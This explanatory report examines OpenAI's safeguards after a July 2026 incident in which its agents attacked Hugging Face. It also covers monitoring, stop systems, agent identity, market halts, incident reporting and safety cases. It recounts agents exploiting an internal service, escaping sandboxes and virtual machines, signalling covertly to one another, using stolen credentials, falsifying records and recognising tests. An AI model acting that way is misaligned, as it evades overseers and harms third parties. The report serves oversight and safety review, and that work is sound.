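Jake Williams, one of the IANS specialists, thinks OpenAI had enough information without the new monitors. Its security staff knew agents were exploiting Artifactory but didn't add monitoring to catch further attempts, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI did block the known flaw and restrict requests to Artifactory, so it did more than his criticism may suggest. But he is right that a service the agents had already taken over deserved closer monitoring than any other.

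### What was in place by December 2026

**Containment** changed the most. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company was training its most advanced models inside virtual machines, behind separate network barriers and without live internet access. Agents use a stored copy of web material instead.

OpenAI also set its own models to attack these defences. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the models escaped from some of the virtual machines and found a way to signal to one another through shared hardware. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added checks for unauthorised collaboration. The test shows how hard it is to separate agents completely, even when they share no files.

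OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes **monitoring** in several stages. A cheap first screen is tuned to miss little, even if it raises many false alarms, and more expensive reviewers examine what it flags. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, this monitoring covers every reinforcement-learning run (training by reward), every evaluation and every setting where the model has tools.

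OpenAI says reviewers also receive a random 5% of the activity that the first screen does not flag. If the screen missed a new kind of misbehaviour in 100 separate cases, the chance that at least one would reach a reviewer would be $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. Random sampling is therefore much better at finding widespread failures than isolated ones.

The September incident is better evidence than the replay because it tested the monitors on a live event. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

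**Stopping** is now faster. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that OpenAI announced in November. Every research job has an identification number, and the system that runs the models checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. The model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of a stop order. At the average rate of July's message board, agents would post about six messages in that time, compared with about 290 in 30 minutes.

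Control Room blocks all requests if it fails. In early November, this rule already applied to research on the most advanced models and was due to cover other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also checks for models running outside the system. Work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Control Room only stops the model's output, so staff still have to revoke credentials and remove anything the agents have left behind.

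**Training** is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI requires stronger evidence of good behaviour before a model moves to the next stage, but it accepts that it can't yet rely fully on alignment (models behaving as their developers intend). It therefore depends heavily on containment and monitoring during training.

Most of this information comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, whose staff had investigated the July attack, tested OpenAI's safeguards for three weeks and found several weaknesses, according to РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its systems. METR, one of the four, is to assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face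 attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI's response has slowed its research and releases. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Many other research projects had to wait until they met a stricter security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. The company acknowledges that the September pause hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, and that its new requirements slow releases.

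Some of the disruption came from adding safeguards late. If OpenAI had isolated its agents properly in May, it might have avoided at least the first pause. But permanent safeguards have ongoing drawbacks. Agents that train on stored web pages get less practice with live websites, which many customers will want them to use. If a central stop blocks everything when it fails, an ordinary fault can halt all research.

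Reid and colleagues warn that some ways of overseeing agents depend on properties of current models that may not last. One such property is probably that agents write out their intentions in readable reasoning. If developers punish agents for what they write there, the agents may learn to leave it out while behaving just as badly.

Stopping some systems is dangerous. Blocking all requests is a sensible default for a research job, but patients could die if infusion pumps shut down whenever the agents failed. The hospital's safe default is to stop releasing new libraries and keep the pumps running on the last approved one. This is still risky if the last approved library contains the error. Testing a correction on 20 pumps for a day would then leave the other 1,980 with the unsafe limits, so the hospital needs a faster route for corrections, with a pharmacist checking the new limits by hand.

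## Limiting failures between agents with different owners

The purchasing company can switch off its own forty agents, but not a supplier's agent that sends them a false price list. When agents have different owners, each owner controls only part of the system, and a failure can continue in the rest whatever that owner does.

Isolation is no longer enough, because a company that trades with a supplier's agent has to keep a channel open to it. The company also can't inspect that agent's model, instructions or memory. Each side keeps its own logs, and if the logs differ on the details of an order, neither company can prove its version.

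Stopping an agent doesn't cancel what it has already agreed to. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, realises it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit during the negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The seller may already have shipped the servers, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

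### Who can act

Under federated governance, some controls belong to each organisation and others to the shared framework, such as a marketplace's rules and the systems that enforce them. Open environments have no such framework, which leaves nobody to operate many of the controls.

| Failure | What one organisation can do | What a shared framework can add | What open environments lack |
|---|---|---|---|
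| An agent makes an unauthorised deal | Require human approval above a set value | Final confirmation and a cooling-off period | A body that settles disputes |
| Planted instructions spread | Treat messages as untrusted; limit permissions | Monitored channels; tags showing where data came from | An operator that can withdraw a bad tool everywhere |
| Agents exhaust a shared resource | Little, since rivals take what it leaves | Quotas or prices | Anyone able to set a quota |
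| Sellers' agents collude | Monitor its own agents' reasoning | Compare prices across all sellers | A view of the whole market |
| Many agents react at once | Limit how fast its own agents act | Delays and automatic halts | A common stop |
| Nobody can trace the harm | Sign records of its own agents' actions | A shared identity system and log | An issuer of identities that everyone accepts |

Some owners don't want to use the controls they have. A seller can read its own agent's reasoning, but it profits if the agent colludes, so Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace's rules should require the monitoring. The rules can also require joint tests in a shared sandbox. Without joint tests, a company has to test its agents against imitations of the agents it expects them to meet.

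In an open environment, a company can give its agent a narrow job and few tools. For example, the agent might only answer questions about a product catalogue. Alternatively, the company can keep the agent flexible and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. Either way, the company should assume that strangers' agents may be hostile, because agents are poor at recognising hostile ones. In a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, deceptive agents won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

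### Agent identity

An agent can identify itself with a pair of cryptographic keys. It signs each message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This proves only that the sender holds the private key. To link the agent to a responsible party, the recipient also needs a credential, which is a statement signed by a trusted issuer. For the purchasing company, the process could work like this:

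1. An issuer checks the supplier's company registration and signs a credential that links the supplier to its agent's public key.
2. The supplier's agent sends a price list with its signature and the credential.
3. The purchasing agent checks both, and confirms that the credential is still valid.
4. Each company keeps signed records of what its own agent sent and did.

A signed record can still be false, but the company that signed it can't later deny having made the claim.

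Identifying the owners of agents also helps against Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. On Moltbook, the social platform for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each. An owner with 88 agents could give 88 favourable reviews in a reputation system, unless the system counted all reviews from the same owner as one.

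People can evade such schemes by stealing a key or paying someone else to register. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents used login details stolen from Hugging Face users, so a record based on logins alone would have pointed to the victims. A valid identity also doesn't show that an agent is safe, since a well-known company's agent can pass on planted instructions. Identity is most useful for finding an agent's owner after an incident and for refusing agents that have no identity.

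The privacy objection is more serious. If every agent carries its owner's name, shops and websites could combine their records to reconstruct a person's purchases and medical enquiries. Selective disclosure reduces this risk by letting an agent prove one fact without revealing others. For example, an agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its owner's balance. An issuer could also confirm that an agent has a registered owner and release the name only to an investigator, but whoever holds the list of names could still leak or misuse it. It therefore seems sensible to require identification when agents move money or run code on other people's systems, but not when they read a public web page.

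Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because the issuer may not know who relies on it. The usual solution is to make credentials expire quickly. If they last an hour, a compromised agent loses its credential within an hour after the issuer refuses to renew it. However, an outage at the issuer would also leave every honest agent without a credential within an hour. Using several issuers would limit the damage, but a dishonest owner would then need to fool only the most careless of them.

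### Escrow and mediation

Even agents that know each other's owners may not be able to trust each other's promises. In the earlier dispute between two companies, B would not settle because settling would have meant sharing stock data that A could use against it. A would gain $60,000 over two later disputes by using the data.

A could make its promise believable by placing a bond in escrow, where a third party holds the money and pays it to B if A breaks the promise. If $q$ is the chance that somebody proves a breach and $D$ is the bond, A gains nothing by breaking its promise when

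$$qD \ge 60{,}000$$

At $q$ = 0.5, the bond has to be $120,000. B can then settle for $45,000 instead of going to court and paying an expected $75,000.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that agents deposit bonds before taking on high-stakes tasks. A smart contract, a program that releases money when set conditions are met, would hold the bond. The program can confirm that a payment arrived but not that an agent kept the spirit of a promise, so an independent AI judge would have to decide. If the judge wrongly finds a breach in 2% of cases, an honest company loses an average of $2,400 on each $120,000 bond. Raising the bond to compensate for breaches the judge misses therefore also increases the amount honest companies lose to wrongful findings.

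A neutral party can also help when the problem is private information. In another of the earlier disputes, B made a low offer because A couldn't prove that its evidence was strong, and they went to court half the time. If a neutral expert could confirm how strong the evidence was without revealing it, B would pay $75,000 for a strong case and $15,000 for a weak one. B's average cost would fall from $60,000 to $45,000, and neither company would pay for a lawsuit.

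Mediation can work even if the mediator has no power to punish. In the earlier example of two hospital groups, both agents hoard a scarce drug, which costs each group $50,000, when it would cost each only $20,000 if both ordered normally. Each group could instead let a mediator place its orders. The mediator would order normally if both groups used it, but if only one did, it would hoard for that group.

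When both groups use the mediator, each pays $20,000. A group that stays out faces a rival that hoards, so its cost rises to at least $50,000. If the other group stays out, using the mediator costs no more than the best alternative. So neither group can do better by staying out.

The mediator has to know who has delegated, and both groups have to believe it will follow the rule. Using a mediator could also break competition law, since sellers could use one to keep prices high. A regulator would need to check who loses from the cooperation.

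### Charges and limits

An agent may harm others without breaking any promise. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents for such harm, as governments tax pollution. In one of their examples, an agent fills a shared database with text that mostly repeats existing entries. This makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so the agent would pay a fee that rises with the amount of repetition.

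Suppose 200 agents share the database, and a redundant entry is worth 50 cents to the agent that adds it but costs each of the others one cent. The total harm to the others is 199 × $0.01 = $1.99. If adding entries is free, the agent adds it, but a fee of $1.99 makes this unprofitable. However, the harm is difficult to measure. Tomašev and colleagues accept that repetition is sometimes useful, so each kind of database would need its own estimate.

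A fixed limit is safer than a charge when a resource can collapse suddenly. In the earlier fishing example, the lake could sustain a yearly catch of 10 tonnes per agent but not 12. If the charge were slightly too low, the agents could overfish and destroy the stock, while a quota of 10 tonnes would protect it even if nobody knew what the fish were worth.

Charges are also a weak defence against catastrophe. If each run of an agent has a one in a million chance of causing a breach that costs $500 million, the correct charge is $500 per run. Nobody can estimate such a small probability accurately, and a tenfold error in the estimate causes a tenfold error in the charge.

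Careful owners may lose business if their safety checks make their agents slower or more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safety certificates that let tested agents charge more, though this works only if customers can trust the certificates.

### Controlled agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues combine these measures in a controlled market for agents. They are mainly concerned that many specialised agents could together become as capable as a general intelligence, without any one developer having built or tested the combined system. Testing each agent separately would not detect this "patchwork AGI", so they propose governing how the agents interact.

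Agents in this market could get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check consequential actions before they affected the real world. Every agent would have a registered owner and role. The market would divide agents into sections, so that an agent that runs code couldn't directly call one that handles private data. Overseers would watch for groups of agents that were rapidly gaining abilities or resources.

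*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes agent economies by whether somebody designed them and how freely they connect to the outside world. It treats an unplanned economy with open connections as the default, and suggests that high-risk sectors may need to test agents in a closed economy first.

The main weakness is that an agent market is valuable only if agents can affect the world outside it, and every connection that lets them do so is a possible route for harm. Human reviewers may not keep up. If the market produces 100,000 consequential actions a day and each takes one minute to check, checking them all would take about 208 people working eight-hour days without a break. Reviewers working at that pace would probably start approving actions without reading them.

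The market would also depend on central services such as the identity register. Anyone who took over the register could admit dangerous agents or expel honest ones, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful group of agents, not only people, might do this. Dividing control among several operators would reduce that danger but make it harder to stop the whole market quickly. Tomašev and colleagues present the market as a research programme, and many of its parts don't exist yet.

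### How stock exchanges stop trading

Stock exchanges already use one of these measures, the automatic halt. American exchanges stop trading shares when the S&P 500 share index falls a set percentage below its previous close, so nobody has to decide whether the fall is serious enough. A 7% fall before 3:25 p.m. stops trading on all of them for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day.

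To restart trading in a share, the exchange where it has its main listing collects buy and sell orders and holds an auction to find an opening price. Resuming where trading stopped, without an auction, could set off the same rush of orders.

The Flash Crash of 2010 was too small to trigger the market-wide trading halt then in force, so regulators later lowered the first threshold from a 10% fall to 7%. The new rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and investment firms reviewed the halts and concluded that they had worked as intended and calmed the market. The evidence is limited because nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, so the halts gave people time to think without removing their reasons for selling.

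China had a much worse experience with a rule it introduced in January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Traders probably rushed to sell while they still could, which pushed prices towards the second threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

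Partial halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders struggled to value funds while some of the shares they held were paused. Similarly, a platform that stops some agents can leave the others working with missing or outdated information.

### Why open agent networks have no equivalent

An exchange can halt trading because orders have to pass through it, and regulators require all American exchanges to follow the same rule. Agents in open environments meet through email, websites, software registries and payment systems, so if one marketplace stops them, they can continue elsewhere.

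Agent networks also have no agreed measure like the S&P 500. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly transactions increase, how much computing power one group controls and how fast agents create new tools. Nobody has the decades of records needed to say which values are dangerous, so any threshold chosen today would be a guess. The Chinese rule shows that a bad threshold can make matters worse.

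They also want to keep the exact triggers secret so that agents can't stay just below them, whereas exchanges publish theirs. Secrecy might weaken the magnet effect, but it makes checking that an operator treats everyone fairly harder for outsiders. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what a halt does and who can end it, and keep only the triggers secret.

Stopping an agent is also riskier than stopping a trade. A trader with an unfilled order can wait, but an agent that stops halfway through updating two hospitals' records may leave them inconsistent. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore stop only non-essential activity and resume it after somebody had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. In an open network, nobody has the authority to make that decision for everyone. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought the operators together, and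 it is unclear whether an operator that ordered a halt would be legally protected if the halt caused disruption.

A voluntary halt would miss everyone who stayed outside it, but it could still stop contagion. If a share $c$ of all agents belong to platforms that stop together, and contacts are random, the reproduction number falls from $R$ to $R(1-c)$. The outbreak then dies out if

$$R(1-c) < 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c > 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

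A third of agents have to take part in the halt at $R$ = 1.5, and 76% at $R$ = 4.2, the top of the range for the purchasing company's agents. The real requirement may be higher because agents that don't take part may deal mainly with one another. A halt of this kind also doesn't stop a hostile agent that can act alone.

### Sharing reports of incidents

Owners can learn more from rare failures if they share reports of them. Suppose 50 companies use similar agents, and each has a 1% chance of a near miss in any month. On average, a single company would see a near miss about every eight years, but the group would see one every two months.

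A company that reports an incident risks its reputation, while others get most of the benefit, so companies report too little. Confidential reporting reduces this problem. American pilots, for example, can report mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting access to agent incident reports to approved overseers and monitoring systems, since attackers could use the details. Companies can also share patterns without sharing the underlying records. In a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection this way.

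On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for responding to incidents that occur while developers train or test agents. The practices include notifying the government, but they are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

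National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. They also define near misses, which could make different companies' reports comparable. But an action caused by an attacker's planted instructions counts as instructed. An infection that spreads between two companies' agents may therefore have to go through ordinary cybersecurity reporting, and an analyst who counts only control incidents would miss it.

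Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The July attack gives this concern some support. OpenAI did not learn of its role until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. If Hugging Face had been able to send details of the stolen credentials to every large AI developer at once, OpenAI might have recognised them sooner.

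### Liability and insurance

Liability gives owners a reason to prevent harm to outsiders, but it works poorly when the possible harm exceeds what the owner can pay. Suppose a company with $1 million in assets runs agents that have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $500 million breach. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $1,000. A safeguard that costs $10,000 and halves the risk would save outsiders about $250,000 a year but reduce the company's expected loss by only $500.

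Compulsory insurance could fix this. An insurer that has to pay the full $500 million would charge at least $500,000 without the safeguard and could charge about half that with it, so the company would buy the safeguard. Insurers could also refuse to cover agents without basic controls. But they would need a credible estimate of the probability of such a loss (0.1% in this example), and a flaw in a popular model could lead to claims from hundreds of customers on the same day.

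Blame is harder to assign when harm arises from the interaction between agents. Neither bookseller's pricing program would have caused a price spiral alone. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the law already holds a company responsible for what its employees do together, and they suggest a similar rule for groups of agents. Such a rule would be easier to apply to agents that work together under a contract than to strangers' agents that happen to react to each other. Courts could let a victim claim the full amount from any owner involved and leave the owners to divide the cost. This helps the victim, but the richest owner may end up paying for harm that was mostly another owner's fault.

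### What existed by December 2026

| Area | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Card networks that recognise purchases made by agents | The same for other kinds of commitment |
| Identity | Standards for keys and credentials | An issuer that most owners trust |
| Reputation | A registry under development in an MIT project | A system that resists fake identities and overly favourable reviews |
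| Incidents | Public databases and voluntary American practices | A shared channel for near misses |
| Halts | Stops that one organisation applies to its own agents | A stop that works across platforms |
| Controlled markets | Detailed proposals | A large working example |

Payments are the most advanced area. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some customers of two banks. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. Card networks had an advantage because their rules already bound banks and shops.

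NIST's work on identity is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed demonstrating how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The initial effort excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which are the hardest cases in open environments.

In August, NIST warned against letting agents use people's own login details, because nobody can then tell who acted. It also warned against relying on human approval, because people who receive too many requests start approving them automatically. NIST considered how to tell consumers from their agents an open question, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*.

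*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles shaped partly by more than 600 responses to the concept paper. Under them, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, has temporary, revocable access, and can't alter the record of its actions. The principles cover consumers' agents as well as companies', but NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The programme entry for a 10 November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still described the demonstration project as planned.

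Better standards won't by themselves produce an issuer that strangers trust. Websites had a similar problem with the certificates that secure their connections, and Let's Encrypt largely solved it by issuing them free and automatically. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body may be best placed to do the same for agents, but none has taken on the job.

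## Judging whether an analysis is good enough

The person who accepts or rejects the finished analysis usually did none of the work. They may be a hospital's medical director, a regulator or a company's board member. A list of scenarios and probabilities is hard for them to judge because it doesn't show what the conclusion depends on.

The analysis ends in a structured argument called a safety case, which is meant to show this. Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to companies that develop the most capable models, but not to those that build products on them. The hospital would therefore need its own safety case for its four agents, even if the model's developer had written one for the model.

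### A sketch of a safety case

Suppose a company wants to test hacking agents in a closed environment, in groups of up to 100. Its safety case could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No group of up to 100 agents in this environment can reach an outside system during a run of up to 24 hours |
| Argument | Agents can get out only through a service or connection that leads outside. The company has listed all of these. Each is closed to the agents, even if they pool everything they can do |
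| Evidence | Records of network traffic; a harmless program that tries each connection; attempts by groups of 100 agents to get out |
| Conditions | Only the named models and software versions; no new services; no exceptions for individual runs; someone on duty who can stop the run |

The claim is about what the agents *can* do, so it doesn't depend on their good intentions. Stelling and colleagues list three arguments developers typically use: the model lacks a dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. The company relies on safeguards. If it argued that its agents wouldn't try to leave, it would need evidence about their behaviour, and that evidence is weak if the agents can recognise a test.

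Tests alone can't support the claim. Even if 30 groups all failed to escape, that would show only that the chance of an escape is below about 10% per run. The claim therefore depends mostly on the list of connections being complete.

Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases and estimates that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. It thinks that a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible and that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

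### How one undeclared service defeats the case

Suppose the agents install software from an internal server that isn't on the list because another team runs it. The agents can write to this server, which can reach the internet. The second step of the argument is then false, and the third doesn't cover this server. All the evidence may still be accurate, since the harmless program tried every connection it was given.

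Like the shared password in the earlier fault tree, the server gives agents a way past several safeguards at once. If two barriers each fail independently in 1% of runs, both fail in 1 run in 10,000. If there is also a 5% chance that agents can use the server to get past both, the rate rises 500-fold, to about 1 in 20.

OpenAI's agents used the internal service Artifactory in this way before the July attack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the exchange of requests and answers through Artifactory during training is also one of six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September.

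An undeclared service can be so basic that nobody thinks of it as a service. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent had to identify the author of a blog post, but its search tool returned nothing useful. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the agent reached a public chatbot through the environment's misconfigured address-lookup service.

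After the July attack, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This makes a complete list of services easier to write, but a reviewer still has to check it, which she can do by comparing it with the network traffic. If the traffic shows 20 services and the list omits one, the company shouldn't just add that service and resubmit the case. Assuming the traffic is a fair sample, the list omits about 5% of all services, or about three in an environment with 60.

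### Questions for the reviewer

The order of these questions matters. If the analysis leaves out a shared service, for example, its probabilities describe a different system from the one the company will run, so there is little point in checking them.

1. Were interactions between agents inside the boundary? The analysis fails if it makes a claim about groups but every test ran one agent at a time. It also fails if the list of services comes from design documents and nobody compared it with what the agents contacted.

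2. Who could add scenarios? It is a bad sign if every scenario came from the team that wants to launch the system. Any OpenAI employee can now flag suspected misbehaviour for review and appeal to senior leadership if overruled, as Fried and Sabin report. A reviewer can ask how many scenarios arrived by a route like this and what happened to them.

3. Which independence assumptions carry the result? The reviewer should ask for the result twice, once with independent safeguards and once with a tenth of their failures shared. For two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, the chance that both fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If the company tolerates 1 in 5,000, its conclusion rests on independence, and it needs evidence for that. The sign of failure is that it has none.

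4. What would change the estimate? The company should name the observations in advance, such as a single unexplained connection to an outside system. If it can't name any, or if near misses have already happened and the estimate hasn't moved, the number probably doesn't depend on evidence.

5. Who can halt the deployment? The warning sign is that the only person who can stop it would also miss a deadline by doing so, or that nobody has tried the stop. On 20 September, OpenAI's run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and somebody cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI.

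The fifth question is often hard to answer from published documents. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group that studies the risk therefore can't impose a safeguard alone. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its judgements about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group. A reader can't tell from that wording when a review is required.

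A bad answer doesn't have to end the project, because the reviewer can accept a narrower claim. If the company tested only single agents, she can accept the claim for one agent per environment and reject it for groups. She can also accept it for an hour when the company asked for a day. But she shouldn't approve the broad claim on the condition that somebody supplies the evidence later, because the agents will already be running by then.

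### What the law requires

The law gives reviewers little guidance on how good an analysis has to be. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks have to model those risks (work out how they could lead to harm) and estimate them. The code calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that neither the code nor experts in the field have settled what those are. One developer could submit a detailed Bayesian network and another a few pages of prose, and both could claim to meet the standard. A reviewer therefore can't infer from a signature that the developer modelled interactions between agents.

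California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to a million dollars per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may discourage the precise commitments a reviewer needs, because a company that promises to pause "as appropriate" is much harder to fine than one that promises to pause when an agent escapes.

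A reviewer also has to check which systems a company's legal documents cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the European and Californian rules, applies to released covered models. It applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks from a model circumventing oversight. Most of the agents in the July attack ran an unreleased model, so for them the scope of this internal exception would have mattered more than the framework's provisions on released models.

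### What independent assessments have found

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, and the median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice for each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal without developing new practices.

A company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Companies could therefore fix much of their governance by copying one another, but nobody has yet shown them how to do risk analysis well. Their current governance scores are still poor. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

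Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors'. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. If each company allowed itself 10% more risk than the last one to release a model, the accepted risk would rise by 61% after five releases.

For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR examined agents' behaviour rather than companies' promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some escaped from sandboxes, and some tried to hide what they had done.

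The two assessments can't confirm or refute each other, because a company can have a vague framework and careful engineers, or the reverse. METR's count also isn't a safety ranking, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that barely looks. The 44 incidents are more useful to a reviewer than the scores, since she can check whether the analysis includes a scenario like each one.

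### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing to train the most advanced models by reinforcement learning. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity not found in aviation or nuclear power.

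OpenAI's first guidelines cover training data, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should attack every service a model could touch during training, including stores of copied web pages. This would be a good way to look for undeclared services. Developers should also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, which matters because agents falsified some records in July. Another guideline is to track how often models recognise a test and to set a rate that blocks further progress, so the developer has to state in advance what result would change its decision.

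The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

OpenAI is right that nobody can yet argue as rigorously about a new model's behaviour as engineers can about a reactor. It is easier to argue rigorously about containment, because the company built the environment and can inspect it. A more capable model may still find a flaw that no earlier model could, but the company can respond by making the safety case expire whenever the model changes.

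### Evaluators inside the companies

A company that writes and approves its own safety case is judging its own work. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. They also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents or how its staff respond to an alert. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from more access, but the July attack supports its argument.

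In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Both companies also signed the voluntary White House accord, in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the arrangement began on 15 October with six people from METR, who have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR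 is the only evaluator with this much access. At the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison is generous, because Anthropic chose METR and banks can't choose their regulators. Six people can also examine only a small part of what a large developer's agents do. If each read 100 transcripts a day, they would need about 42 years to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic's search for escaped agents flagged. They will have to rely on samples, or on models that may share the agents' blind spots.

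Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of partners in its November agreements with four outside organisations, and for signing them voluntarily. He thinks the agreements plausibly meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, as OpenAI claims, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access. A reviewer should therefore check what an evaluator could see and publish before giving any weight to the word "independent".

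### Independent investigations

Embedded evaluators can look for problems before an incident. Soon after OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack, METR called for companies to log all such incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones.

METR wants investigators to establish what happened and then trace it to its root cause. This means finding out whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fix would remove the cause. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to do the following:

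- run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
- read complete transcripts and interview staff;
- search the training data for similar incidents;
- ideally, remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower account first. Its later investigation with Redwood Research was closer to this first step than to a full inquiry, because it lasted six days and the investigators could not run the main model involved.

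Investigators also depend on the records companies keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an incident into flaws in the system, conditions around it, and errors in how the agent understood or carried out its task. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases rarely contain this information, because reporting to them is voluntary and an agent's reasoning or browsing history can be sensitive.

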